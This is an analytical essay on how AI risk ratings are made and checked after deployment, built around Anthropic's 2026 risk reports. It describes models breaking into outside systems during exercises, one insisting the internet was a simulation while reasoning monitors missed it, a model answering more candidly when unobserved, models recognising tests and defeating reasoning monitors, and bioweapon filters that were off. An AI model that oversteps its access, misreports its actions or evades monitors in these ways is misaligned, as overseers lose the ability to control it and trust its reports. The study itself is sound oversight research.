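Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and considers safeguards as well as capabilities. It gives four ratings:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technical progress dangerously | Very low |
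| Help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The sabotage rating mainly concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff used heavily to write code and generate training data. A model used this way could, for example, alter the results of safety research. Anthropic argued that it had little reason to expect the model to have dangerous goals, and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model could not have fooled the tests and had limited ability to complete long tasks or reason in ways nobody could read. The company relied on monitoring and security controls to catch any remaining sabotage.

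As part of its evidence, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models as a reason not to expect dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 differs little from those models, so it is unlikely to have suddenly become good at deceiving testers and is likely to behave in use much as it does in tests. For the same reason, the automated tools that worked on earlier models should still work on it.

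Boeing reasoned similarly when it relied on the record of industrial battery cells, and Anthropic's argument has the same weakness if the new model differs from earlier ones in an important way. Anthropic's record is also short if each model counts as one trial. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, even ten successes in a row would leave an 8% risk that the next model fails. Any lower estimate has to rest on the similarity between models, and there is no accepted way to measure it.

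Anthropic and METR also assessed the model's risk without knowing about an earlier incident. In January 2026, a month before the report, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered this only in August. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating, partly because the model's first weeks of public use had passed without a major incident.

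### The test that Claude Mythos Preview passed

Arguments that a new model will behave like the last one are weaker when the new model is much more capable. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April, could find large numbers of severe software flaws without human help, which earlier Claude models could not do. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version widely, it spent 24 hours testing the model for misaligned behaviour. The test missed behaviour that the company later found in internal use.

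A short test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something alarming once in 100,000 interactions. Testers who run 20,000 interactions in a day have an 18% chance of seeing it. If staff then use the model 50,000 times a day, they will produce about 15 cases in a month. The test is still useful for finding common faults, but the staff's first month of use is in effect a second test, in which faults can affect real systems.

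Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz relays the company's explanation that a model can be the best aligned so far and still have the most dangerous failures. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half.

By the summer, Anthropic's staff were heavily using a still more capable model, which the company calls Model 2 and does not plan to release. The model had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a public release.

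### Why the misalignment rating rose

For almost a year, Anthropic used nearly the same words to describe the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe of their own accord. The wording first appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
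| April 2026, for Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

The scale is coarse enough that in April Anthropic kept the same label even though it thought the risk had risen. In August it renamed the category from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings", so the last two ratings may not cover exactly the same thing.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security exercises, and it later found the January case. One outside partner had built all four exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

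People disagree about what the incidents show about Claude's goals. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, then retreated from that letter. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Whatever the models' goals were, the incidents disproved the assumption that these exercises were isolated from the real world.

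Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and staff came across these while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

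The search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. By the calculation used for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful attacks, the 95% lower limit on the search's detection rate is 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. A search that missed 53% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. These four may also have been easier to find than most, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

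Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. That may sound contradictory, but a company can keep its argument and still lose confidence in it. Suppose that the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it has a serious flaw. An assessor who is 95% confident in the argument puts the overall risk at

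0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

If surprising incidents reduce that confidence to 80%, the overall risk becomes

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

The estimate has tripled, although the argument itself still gives 0.1%. Strigini made the same kind of calculation for newly certified airliners. Anthropic published no such figures, and senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

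A more concrete failure concerned biological weapons. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that read a model's traffic and block exchanges that could help someone build such a weapon. These classifiers were among the main safeguards that supported the February rating for existing kinds of weapons.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, or 400,000 a day. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw any of this traffic.

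Outside firms had hired the contractors, and many did not screen people well enough to keep out would-be attackers. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have found a job at such a firm, for instance in red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses).

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent through the platforms in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

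| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have been for either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

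The evidence is good for the 62 transcripts and weaker for the red-teaming exercises. If none of the 30 red-teaming transcripts that staff read was misuse, the 95% upper limit on the misuse rate in that group is still about 10%, or some 36 transcripts. Misuse was also hardest to recognise in this group, because an attacker with a red-teaming job would have had an excuse for asking dangerous questions. The result also depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate that number by planting known examples among the messages and counting how many Sonnet 5 flags.

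The search therefore found no harm, but the gap refuted part of the February argument because Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. This is the same mistake as leaving shower vapour out of an estimate of inhaled contaminants. Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for this risk to "low" and wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

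The company had already learned in April of a second problem on the same platforms, through an outside tip rather than its own monitoring. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access to that model within 90 minutes of learning about it.

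### What outside reviewers could check

METR reviewed the reports several times, with different amounts of access. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating. METR was criticizing the argument for the rating, so the risk could still have been very low.

In October METR reviewed the August section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak steps in its argument, but they can't discover what the company left out. A similar review in February would have had little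 chance of finding the contractors' unfiltered traffic.

METR also received extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the models had not crossed its early warning threshold, and thought they might plausibly have done so already.

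Anthropic defines that threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed up the work. The company says its research has become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Checking this requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. If a project took 7 months, an estimate of 12 months without AI means it went 1.7 times as fast, while an estimate of 15 months gives 2.1 times, which is over the threshold. Anthropic's clearest tests can't settle the question, because the models already score so high on them that further gains no longer show.

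### What a rating in words would have to predict

Monitoring can show that a risk rating was wrong only if the rating is specific enough for some results to contradict it. Some organisations define their probability terms numerically. In the reports of the UN's climate panel, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, while in US intelligence assessments it means 5% to 20%. Anthropic's February summary gave no probabilities for its ratings, so readers could not tell how bad the record would have to be to contradict a rating of "very low".

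Words are also hard to combine. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one claim is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which nobody has discovered, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it. Two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each line of evidence would lead someone who started at even odds to that figure. If all four are independent, their combined odds are

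(20/80) × (20/80) × (35/65) × (35/65) ≈ 0.018

which is a probability of about 1.8%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the model did not recognise the tests, the true figure could stay near 20%. A reader needs to know how far the evidence overlaps, as well as what the words mean.

Monitoring could hardly test an estimated probability of catastrophe, although such an estimate would be clearer. If one assessor puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%, they give a year without a catastrophe a 99% and a 90% chance respectively, so such a year barely favours the first estimate. By the rule of three, confirming that the risk is no higher than 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe under unchanged conditions. Estimates of sabotage risk are even harder to test, because in February Anthropic defined the harm as a large increase in the likelihood of some later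 catastrophe, for example by half. Nobody could observe the difference if sabotage raised that likelihood from 2% to 3%.

A rating is therefore testable only if it includes predictions about events that are more common than the harm itself. Anthropic came close to this in February, when it wrote that sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex work and people reviewed their output closely, but highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. If Anthropic had tied the "very low" rating to a minimum share of code changes that a person had reviewed, its own records could have shown whether that condition still held.

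A forecast of incidents would also be testable, but the developer has to say before release whether it counts incidents or their causes. Suppose a developer predicts an average of at most 0.5 break-ins to outside systems in six months, and later finds four. If the forecast were right and the break-ins were independent, the chance of four or more would be at most about 1 in 570, so the forecast was almost certainly too low. But if all four resulted from one partner's configuration error, as at Anthropic, they are closer to one failure than to four. The chance of at least one failure could be as high as 39% under the forecast, so this would be no reason to reject it.

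The thresholds also have to stay the same between reports. Until August, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" people who want to make them. The new threshold is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company now says its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but someone who compared only the reports' conclusions would miss that the models might have crossed the old threshold.

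OpenAI's numerical forecasts have the opposite limitation. Two weeks of traffic were enough to refute the forecast for calculator hacking, but an error in that forecast endangers nobody. A developer could put a judgement about catastrophe in the same document as a set of numerical forecasts, and reconsider the judgement if the forecasts failed.

### Duties to monitor and revise

Four sets of rules now link monitoring to the estimate made before release:

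| Rules | Who measures | What triggers a revision | Who receives the results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider, partly with data from organisations that use the system | Signs of new risks or of failure to meet the Act's requirements | National authorities, for serious incidents | Postponed to December 2027 for most high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The developer, with some outside evaluators | Reason to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | The EU's AI Office | Applies to companies that signed it |
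| California's SB 53 | The developer | An annual review, or a new or substantially changed model | The state's Office of Emergency Services and the public | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3 | Anthropic | Three to six months since the last report, or a significant new model | The public, with redactions | In force, but Anthropic can change it |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, rather than general-purpose models such as Claude. Providers must collect data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 9 requires them to use these data when they reassess the system's risks. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, and sooner if someone has died. These duties were due to begin in August 2026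 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them. For AI built into products such as machinery, the new date is August 2028.

The Code of Practice has the most specific triggers for updating a risk assessment. Developers must update theirs if a model gains important new capabilities or tools, if people start using it in a materially different way, or if a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on the original assessment. When a change is planned, they must do this before it takes effect. For their most capable models, they normally have to update the assessment at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Code is voluntary, but the law requires developers to assess and reduce the largest risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

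SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, by default every three months. All developers of models above the training threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Most of the law's definitions of such an incident require that somebody has been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to compare their earlier risk estimates with what happened.

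Anthropic's policy requires a new risk report every three to six months. When the company releases a significantly different model, it must explain how the last report's conclusions change. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do this after realising that an update is necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that no finding in a report automatically stops a release, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong enough. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic sees the first point as an advantage, because people write more candidly when a bad result doesn't automatically block a release.

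The August report supports Karnofsky to some extent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it did not have to publish. Such disclosure still depends on the company's willingness to continue it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can now demand an outside audit of the reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

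Article 72 would not have applied to the missing classifiers, and the gap would not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody is known to have been hurt. But under the Code, a safeguard's failure on 133 million exchanges would have been a strong reason to update the assessment. The duties under all three depend on someone noticing the problem, which took Anthropic eleven months.

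### Deciding the response in advance

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, attaches measurements to individual claims in a safety argument. The manufacturer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. The main claim rests on narrower ones, for example that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop. The manufacturer defines safety performance indicators for these claims, each combining a measurement with a threshold. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the corresponding claim may be false, and the engineers have to correct the vehicle or the argument.

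Suppose the claim is that the car detects pedestrians at least 40 metres away in 99.9% of encounters. In 2 million encounters, it should detect them late about 2,000 times. If the logs show 3,000 late detections, the claim is false, even if the car always braked in time to avoid hitting anyone. The engineers learn this long before the car has driven the 275 million miles needed to test its rate of fatal crashes. However, the logs may not include pedestrians the car never detected, so the count of failures may be too low.

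Such an indicator could have exposed Anthropic's classifier gap within a day or so. Suppose the claim is that classifiers check all traffic from outside users and contractors. The indicator could then be the number of exchanges the models handle each day minus the number the classifiers check, which should be close to zero. The 400,000 unchecked exchanges on an average day would have crossed any sensible threshold. But the daily total would have to come from an independent source, such as the records of the computers that run the models. A total taken from a list of known platforms could have left out the contractors' platforms, as the February report did.

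*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting a whole safety case to live data in this way. Software tracks which claims depend on which measurements and documents. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software marks every claim that relies on it, and people decide whether the case still holds. For example, if a developer found that a test environment had internet access, the software would mark the claim that the environment was sealed and the conclusions that relied on it. Without such links, a company has to search a document that may be as long as Anthropic's 186-page August report to find everything the discovery affects.

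Software that marks claims for review when a threshold is crossed makes revision faster, but it doesn't help if the threshold is badly chosen. A developer that tolerates a thousand unexplained internet connections a day will rarely have to revise anything. The software also can't mark a claim that nobody wrote down. Thresholds and automatic marking work best for assumptions that a computer can check continuously, such as whether a filter is running. They work less well for a claim such as "the model has no dangerous goals", which nobody has an agreed way to measure.

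OpenAI has recently moved towards acting on its findings. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment. This tests whether the containment holds without waiting for another accident. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, although the time before anyone gives the order may be much longer.

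OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews a model before its staff can use it and again before public release. What it learns from staff use can therefore inform the decision to release the model, much as in the staged operation that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend. Staff use can reveal faults that a short test misses, as it did with Mythos Preview, before the public has access. To make the second review more than a repeat of the first, OpenAI would have to record what it expected to see during staff use and compare that with what happened.

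## Why monitoring an AI model shows less than measuring an exposure

A developer can revise a risk estimate only if monitoring turns up something that contradicts it. That is less likely with an AI model than with a radio field or a radioactive discharge, because the two kinds of monitoring differ in several ways:

| Question | Radio field or radioactive discharge | Deployed AI model |
|---|---|---|
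| Is there an agreed unit? | Yes: watts per square metre, millisieverts | Only for some behaviours, as a rate per reply |
| Does the harm happen where the measurer can see it? | Surveyors know where to measure the exposure | Often it happens after the text has left the conversation |
| Does the thing measured react? | Hardly | It may behave or answer differently if it expects to be observed |
| Does the source stay the same? | Mostly, within a permit or a power limit | Models, tools and uses change within months |
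| Who holds the instrument? | Operators, regulators and independent laboratories | Mainly the developer |
| How long does detection take? | Minutes for a field, up to about a year for a dose | Up to many months |
| Can someone stop the exposure? | Yes, except for material already released | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights |

### Units and right answers

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that workshop participants often found it unclear what to monitor or how, and had no standards to measure against.

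Measuring how often a model is wrong requires knowing the right answers, which researchers call the ground truth. In real use these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Suppose people ask a model a million medical questions a day, and a doctor needs five minutes to judge each answer. A hundred doctors working eight hours a day could check 9,600 answers daily, less than 1% of the total. They also could not judge some of the advice until they saw how the patient's illness developed.

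Counts of incidents are also hard to compare. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, and participants complained that the counts depend on what journalists cover. If a database lists twice as many incidents this year as last year, the cause may be more harm, more users or more news coverage. Rao and colleagues also found that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that the industry lacks a central body to receive reports. The reporting duties in California and the EU partly fill that gap, but only for serious incidents.

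### Harm outside the conversation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks they exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to continue once they used up their message allowance. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. A grader that labels one reply at a time, as in deployment simulation, would probably have found nothing wrong. Incident databases might also differ on whether to count this as one incident or 25,000.

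Other users split a harmful project into many requests that each look harmless. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotations, as part of a scheme to evade European trade controls. Attackers can also hide among other customers. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month with stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, and mixed their own requests with those of the keys' owners.

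Even a complete conversation may not reveal what someone intends. In biology, the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the person asking may not know which. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Some harm is spread too thinly for anyone to notice. If a chatbot's advice raised a million users' chance of some illness from 2% to 2.1%, it would cause 1,000 of their 21,000 cases. No doctor could tell which patients would have stayed healthy without the advice, and the chatbot's logs would contain only the advice, not who became ill.

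### Judging uplift from real misuse

When Anthropic finds an attacker, it tries to estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm the attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, by considering speed, scale and depth. For example, one group of criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But nobody observed how long the same people would have needed without the model. If they would have needed 6 hours, the model doubled their speed, and if they would have needed 30, it made them ten times as fast. The uplift trials that developers run before release at least have a comparison group.

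In one case, a researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and consisted mainly of clerical help with data analysis and study design. It based this partly on a close reading of the messages and partly on the researcher having used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which it considers incapable of expert-level biology. The second reason is itself a capability estimate, so if testers underestimated those models, Anthropic's estimate of the uplift could also be too low.

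Attackers can also switch models. One platform, which served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, began sending requests to another company's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic could count its own refusals, but the total harm also depends on what the other model answered. A fall in misuse on one company's service may therefore mean only that the misuse has moved to another.

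Records of real misuse show who is trying to misuse a model and how, which tests before release cannot. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both good and harm. Anthropic presents its biology cases as evidence that such institutions routinely evade its controls to use its models for research that could also serve weapons, not as evidence that Claude is about to enable an attack.

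### A subject that reacts and changes

A model may give different answers depending on who it expects to read them. After Claude Mythos 5 broke into an outside system during a test, Anthropic asked it whether its actions could have caused real harm. Its answers were inconsistent, but it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them. Someone who questioned it openly would therefore have got more reassuring answers.

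Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that this Google model recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessors did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results. The model can also often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance offers some protection against complicated sabotage, but less against simple sabotage.

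The source changes too. A base station can steer its beam, but only within the limits of its equipment. A developer can give a model new tools or replace it, and several workshop participants found it hard to keep their monitoring up to date with vendors' releases. The people who misuse a model also adapt. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May, the operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform further through new consumer subscriptions.

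### Who holds the logs

Anyone with a suitable probe can measure a radio field from the street. But outsiders need the developer's logs to study how a hosted model behaves in real use, and even those may be incomplete. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on another company's model. The model's developer has the text the model wrote, the travel company has the bookings, and a bank has the customers' fraud complaints. Someone would have to combine all three to find out whether the agent had helped a fraudster. Rao and colleagues found that logs are often scattered across systems in this way. Employees also use AI services through personal accounts, which their employers cannot monitor.

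AI companies have good reasons not to publish everything they monitor. Conversations contain personal data, and the companies have promised business customers confidentiality. An exposure reading, such as 4 W per square metre, can be published without these problems.

But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking what a developer says about its own failures. After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked for the logs and did not receive them. Anthropic had told Congress that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour, and Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the incident that worried it most. It has also given METR wide-ranging access for an initial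 eight weeks, including access to employees, who may share confidential information. This access is a real outside check, although it depends on the company's consent.

### Months before anyone noticed

Anthropic had the records of its 2026 incidents long before it recognised what they contained. It found the January break-in after about seven months, and the earliest of the others, from April, after about three. It began to review its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. As Casar points out, this was two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May but did not alert others to its significance.

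Such delays make a recent clean record look better than it is. Suppose that incidents happen at a steady rate, and that each has the same chance of coming to light in any month, so that discovery takes m months on average. After T months of use, the share of past incidents that people know about is

1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

If m is four months, people know about 37% of the incidents after four months and 68% after a year. Developers often release a successor within a few months, so they may replace a model before people know about most of its incidents.

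Physical checks can be even slower. Eleven years passed before anyone compared the FOCUS predictions with a large set of field measurements. But a chemist who suspected a problem could have sampled a stream and had an answer within weeks, whereas a developer who suspects rare misconduct by a model may not know which of several hundred million transcripts to read.

### Published weights

With an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, people run their own copies, and the developer has no logs of this use. The developer can count downloads, but one copy may handle a million conversations and another none. Users can also remove the safety training and run the model without filters. Workshop participants described such models to Rao and colleagues as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

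Recalling a physical product is difficult but possible. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, recounts the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 without testing it for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died by then. The inspectors could recover all that remained because each bottle they seized left one fewer in circulation, whereas deleting one copy of an AI model's weights has no effect on the other copies.

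Radioactive material in the sea is a closer parallel, because it can't be recalled either. But laboratories can measure the polonium in Cumbrian lobsters and calculate the dose to people who eat them, whereas inspectors have nothing to sample when a model runs on a private computer.

For open-weight models, developers therefore have to rely almost entirely on the estimate made before release. That estimate also has to allow for years of better prompting and retraining by others, because the developer cannot withdraw the model when someone finds a dangerous use. Publishing the weights does help with checking the estimate, because outsiders can test the model's capabilities as often as they like without asking the developer.

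### From "no harm seen" to "the risk is low"

If nobody has seen a model cause serious harm, how much safer should people think it is? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose that a model is either safe, and causes no serious incidents, or dangerous, and causes λ of them a year on average. Let d be the chance that monitoring detects any given incident, and p the probability, before any monitoring, that the model is dangerous. If incidents are independent, a dangerous model has a clean year with probability e^(−λd), so

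P(dangerous, given a clean year) = p·e^(−λd) / (p·e^(−λd) + 1 − p)

Take p = 20%, λ = 10 and d = 5%. A dangerous model would have a clean year with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%, and the result is

0.2 × 0.61 / (0.2 × 0.61 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

The table gives the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean year, starting from 20% in every case:

| Incidents per year if the model is dangerous | Monitoring detects 90% | Monitoring detects 5% |
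|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 1 | 9% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 18.6% | 19.9% |

A clean record is excellent evidence against harm that is frequent and easy to notice. If a model often deleted its users' files, they would complain within days. But the record provides almost no evidence about a harm expected once in ten years, however good the monitoring is. Lowering the risk estimate from 20% to 5% takes nine weeks without a detected incident in the table's best case and about 310 years in its worst.

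Developers rarely know d. Suppose an assessor thinks monitoring is equally likely to catch 90% of incidents or none. With λ = 10, a clean year reduces the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to only 11%, and further clean years barely reduce it. The clean year rules out a dangerous model under working monitoring, but a dangerous model under broken monitoring would produce the same record. It also raises the probability that the monitoring is broken from 50% to 56%. Broken monitoring is a realistic possibility. The Next Web reported that the setting that disabled Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors also stopped the logging.

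### Whether separate lines of evidence add up

Critics object that companies' risk reports often treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Much of Anthropic's August risk report depends on the claim that its models probably cannot undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, finding no evidence of dangerous goals is only weak evidence that the models don't have them.

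Anthropic answers that it has several lines of evidence, and that all of them would have to fail together. It cites the record of earlier models, and points out that when researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the model's behaviour was easy to spot. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to misbehave in use without having shown any sign of it in training.

Anthropic also argues that a model bent on sabotage would probably have to try many times. If monitoring catches each attempt with a probability of 20%, and the attempts are independent, it will catch at least one of ten with a probability of

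1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The company would then have a chance to limit the damage. This argument is sound if the model's mistakes vary, but weaker if the model repeats one method that works every time. If there is a 20% chance that the monitor can detect that method, the chance of catching the model is 20% whether it makes one attempt or a hundred. Even an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is little help if the first attempt does irreversible harm, and Anthropic addresses such cases with a separate argument.

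The same distinction applies to combining different checks. Suppose that each check misses a dangerous model with a probability of 20%:

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of each check's 20% comes from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

Independent checks quickly become reassuring, but checks that share a weakness level off at 10%. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while insisting in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic later tested the transcript with new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the incident because they also treated the simulation claim as true. Several monitors that read the same reasoning could share this weakness. Physically cutting off internet access does not depend on what the model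 writes, so it adds more protection than another monitor of that kind would.

### What logs and replay make possible

AI developers have one important advantage over most physical inspectors, which is that they can store every word of a conversation and search it years later for something nobody was looking for at the time. A surveyor who did not measure a field on a given day can never find out how strong it was that day. Laboratories can retest an old sample, but only if somebody took and kept it. Anthropic found the January incident only by searching stored conversations.

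A new detector can also work on old records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations to look for models that had escaped their test environments. In the tests it had isolated with its own tools, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, but none had let a model compromise an outside system.

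Developers can even run an incident again. They restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change some of the evidence it receives, and compare what it does. Anthropic used this method to study three of the break-ins:

| Model | What happened | What the replays added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It called the internet a simulation and continued its attack | Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, and only unambiguous proof stopped it |
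| Claude Opus 4.7 | It knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it attack much less often |
| Internal research model | It stopped when it realised that the systems were real | In most replays it carried on attacking |

The replays suggest that it may have been luck that the research model stopped once it discovered the truth. Anyone with only the original record could have concluded that it reliably does so. Air accident investigators, by contrast, cannot send the same crew back to the same moment fifty times. The new evidence also led Anthropic to revise its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and had largely accepted the models' statements about what they believed.

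Old incidents are also useful for testing new safeguards. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three break-ins, and a filter in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but the designers already knew what the incidents looked like, so the filters may do worse on unfamiliar incidents.

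Replay also requires a log, and some business customers use services that retain no data. The developer must still have the old model, too. A replay shows what a model would do, but not what happened to the people affected. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

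### Estimating a rate from partly labelled data

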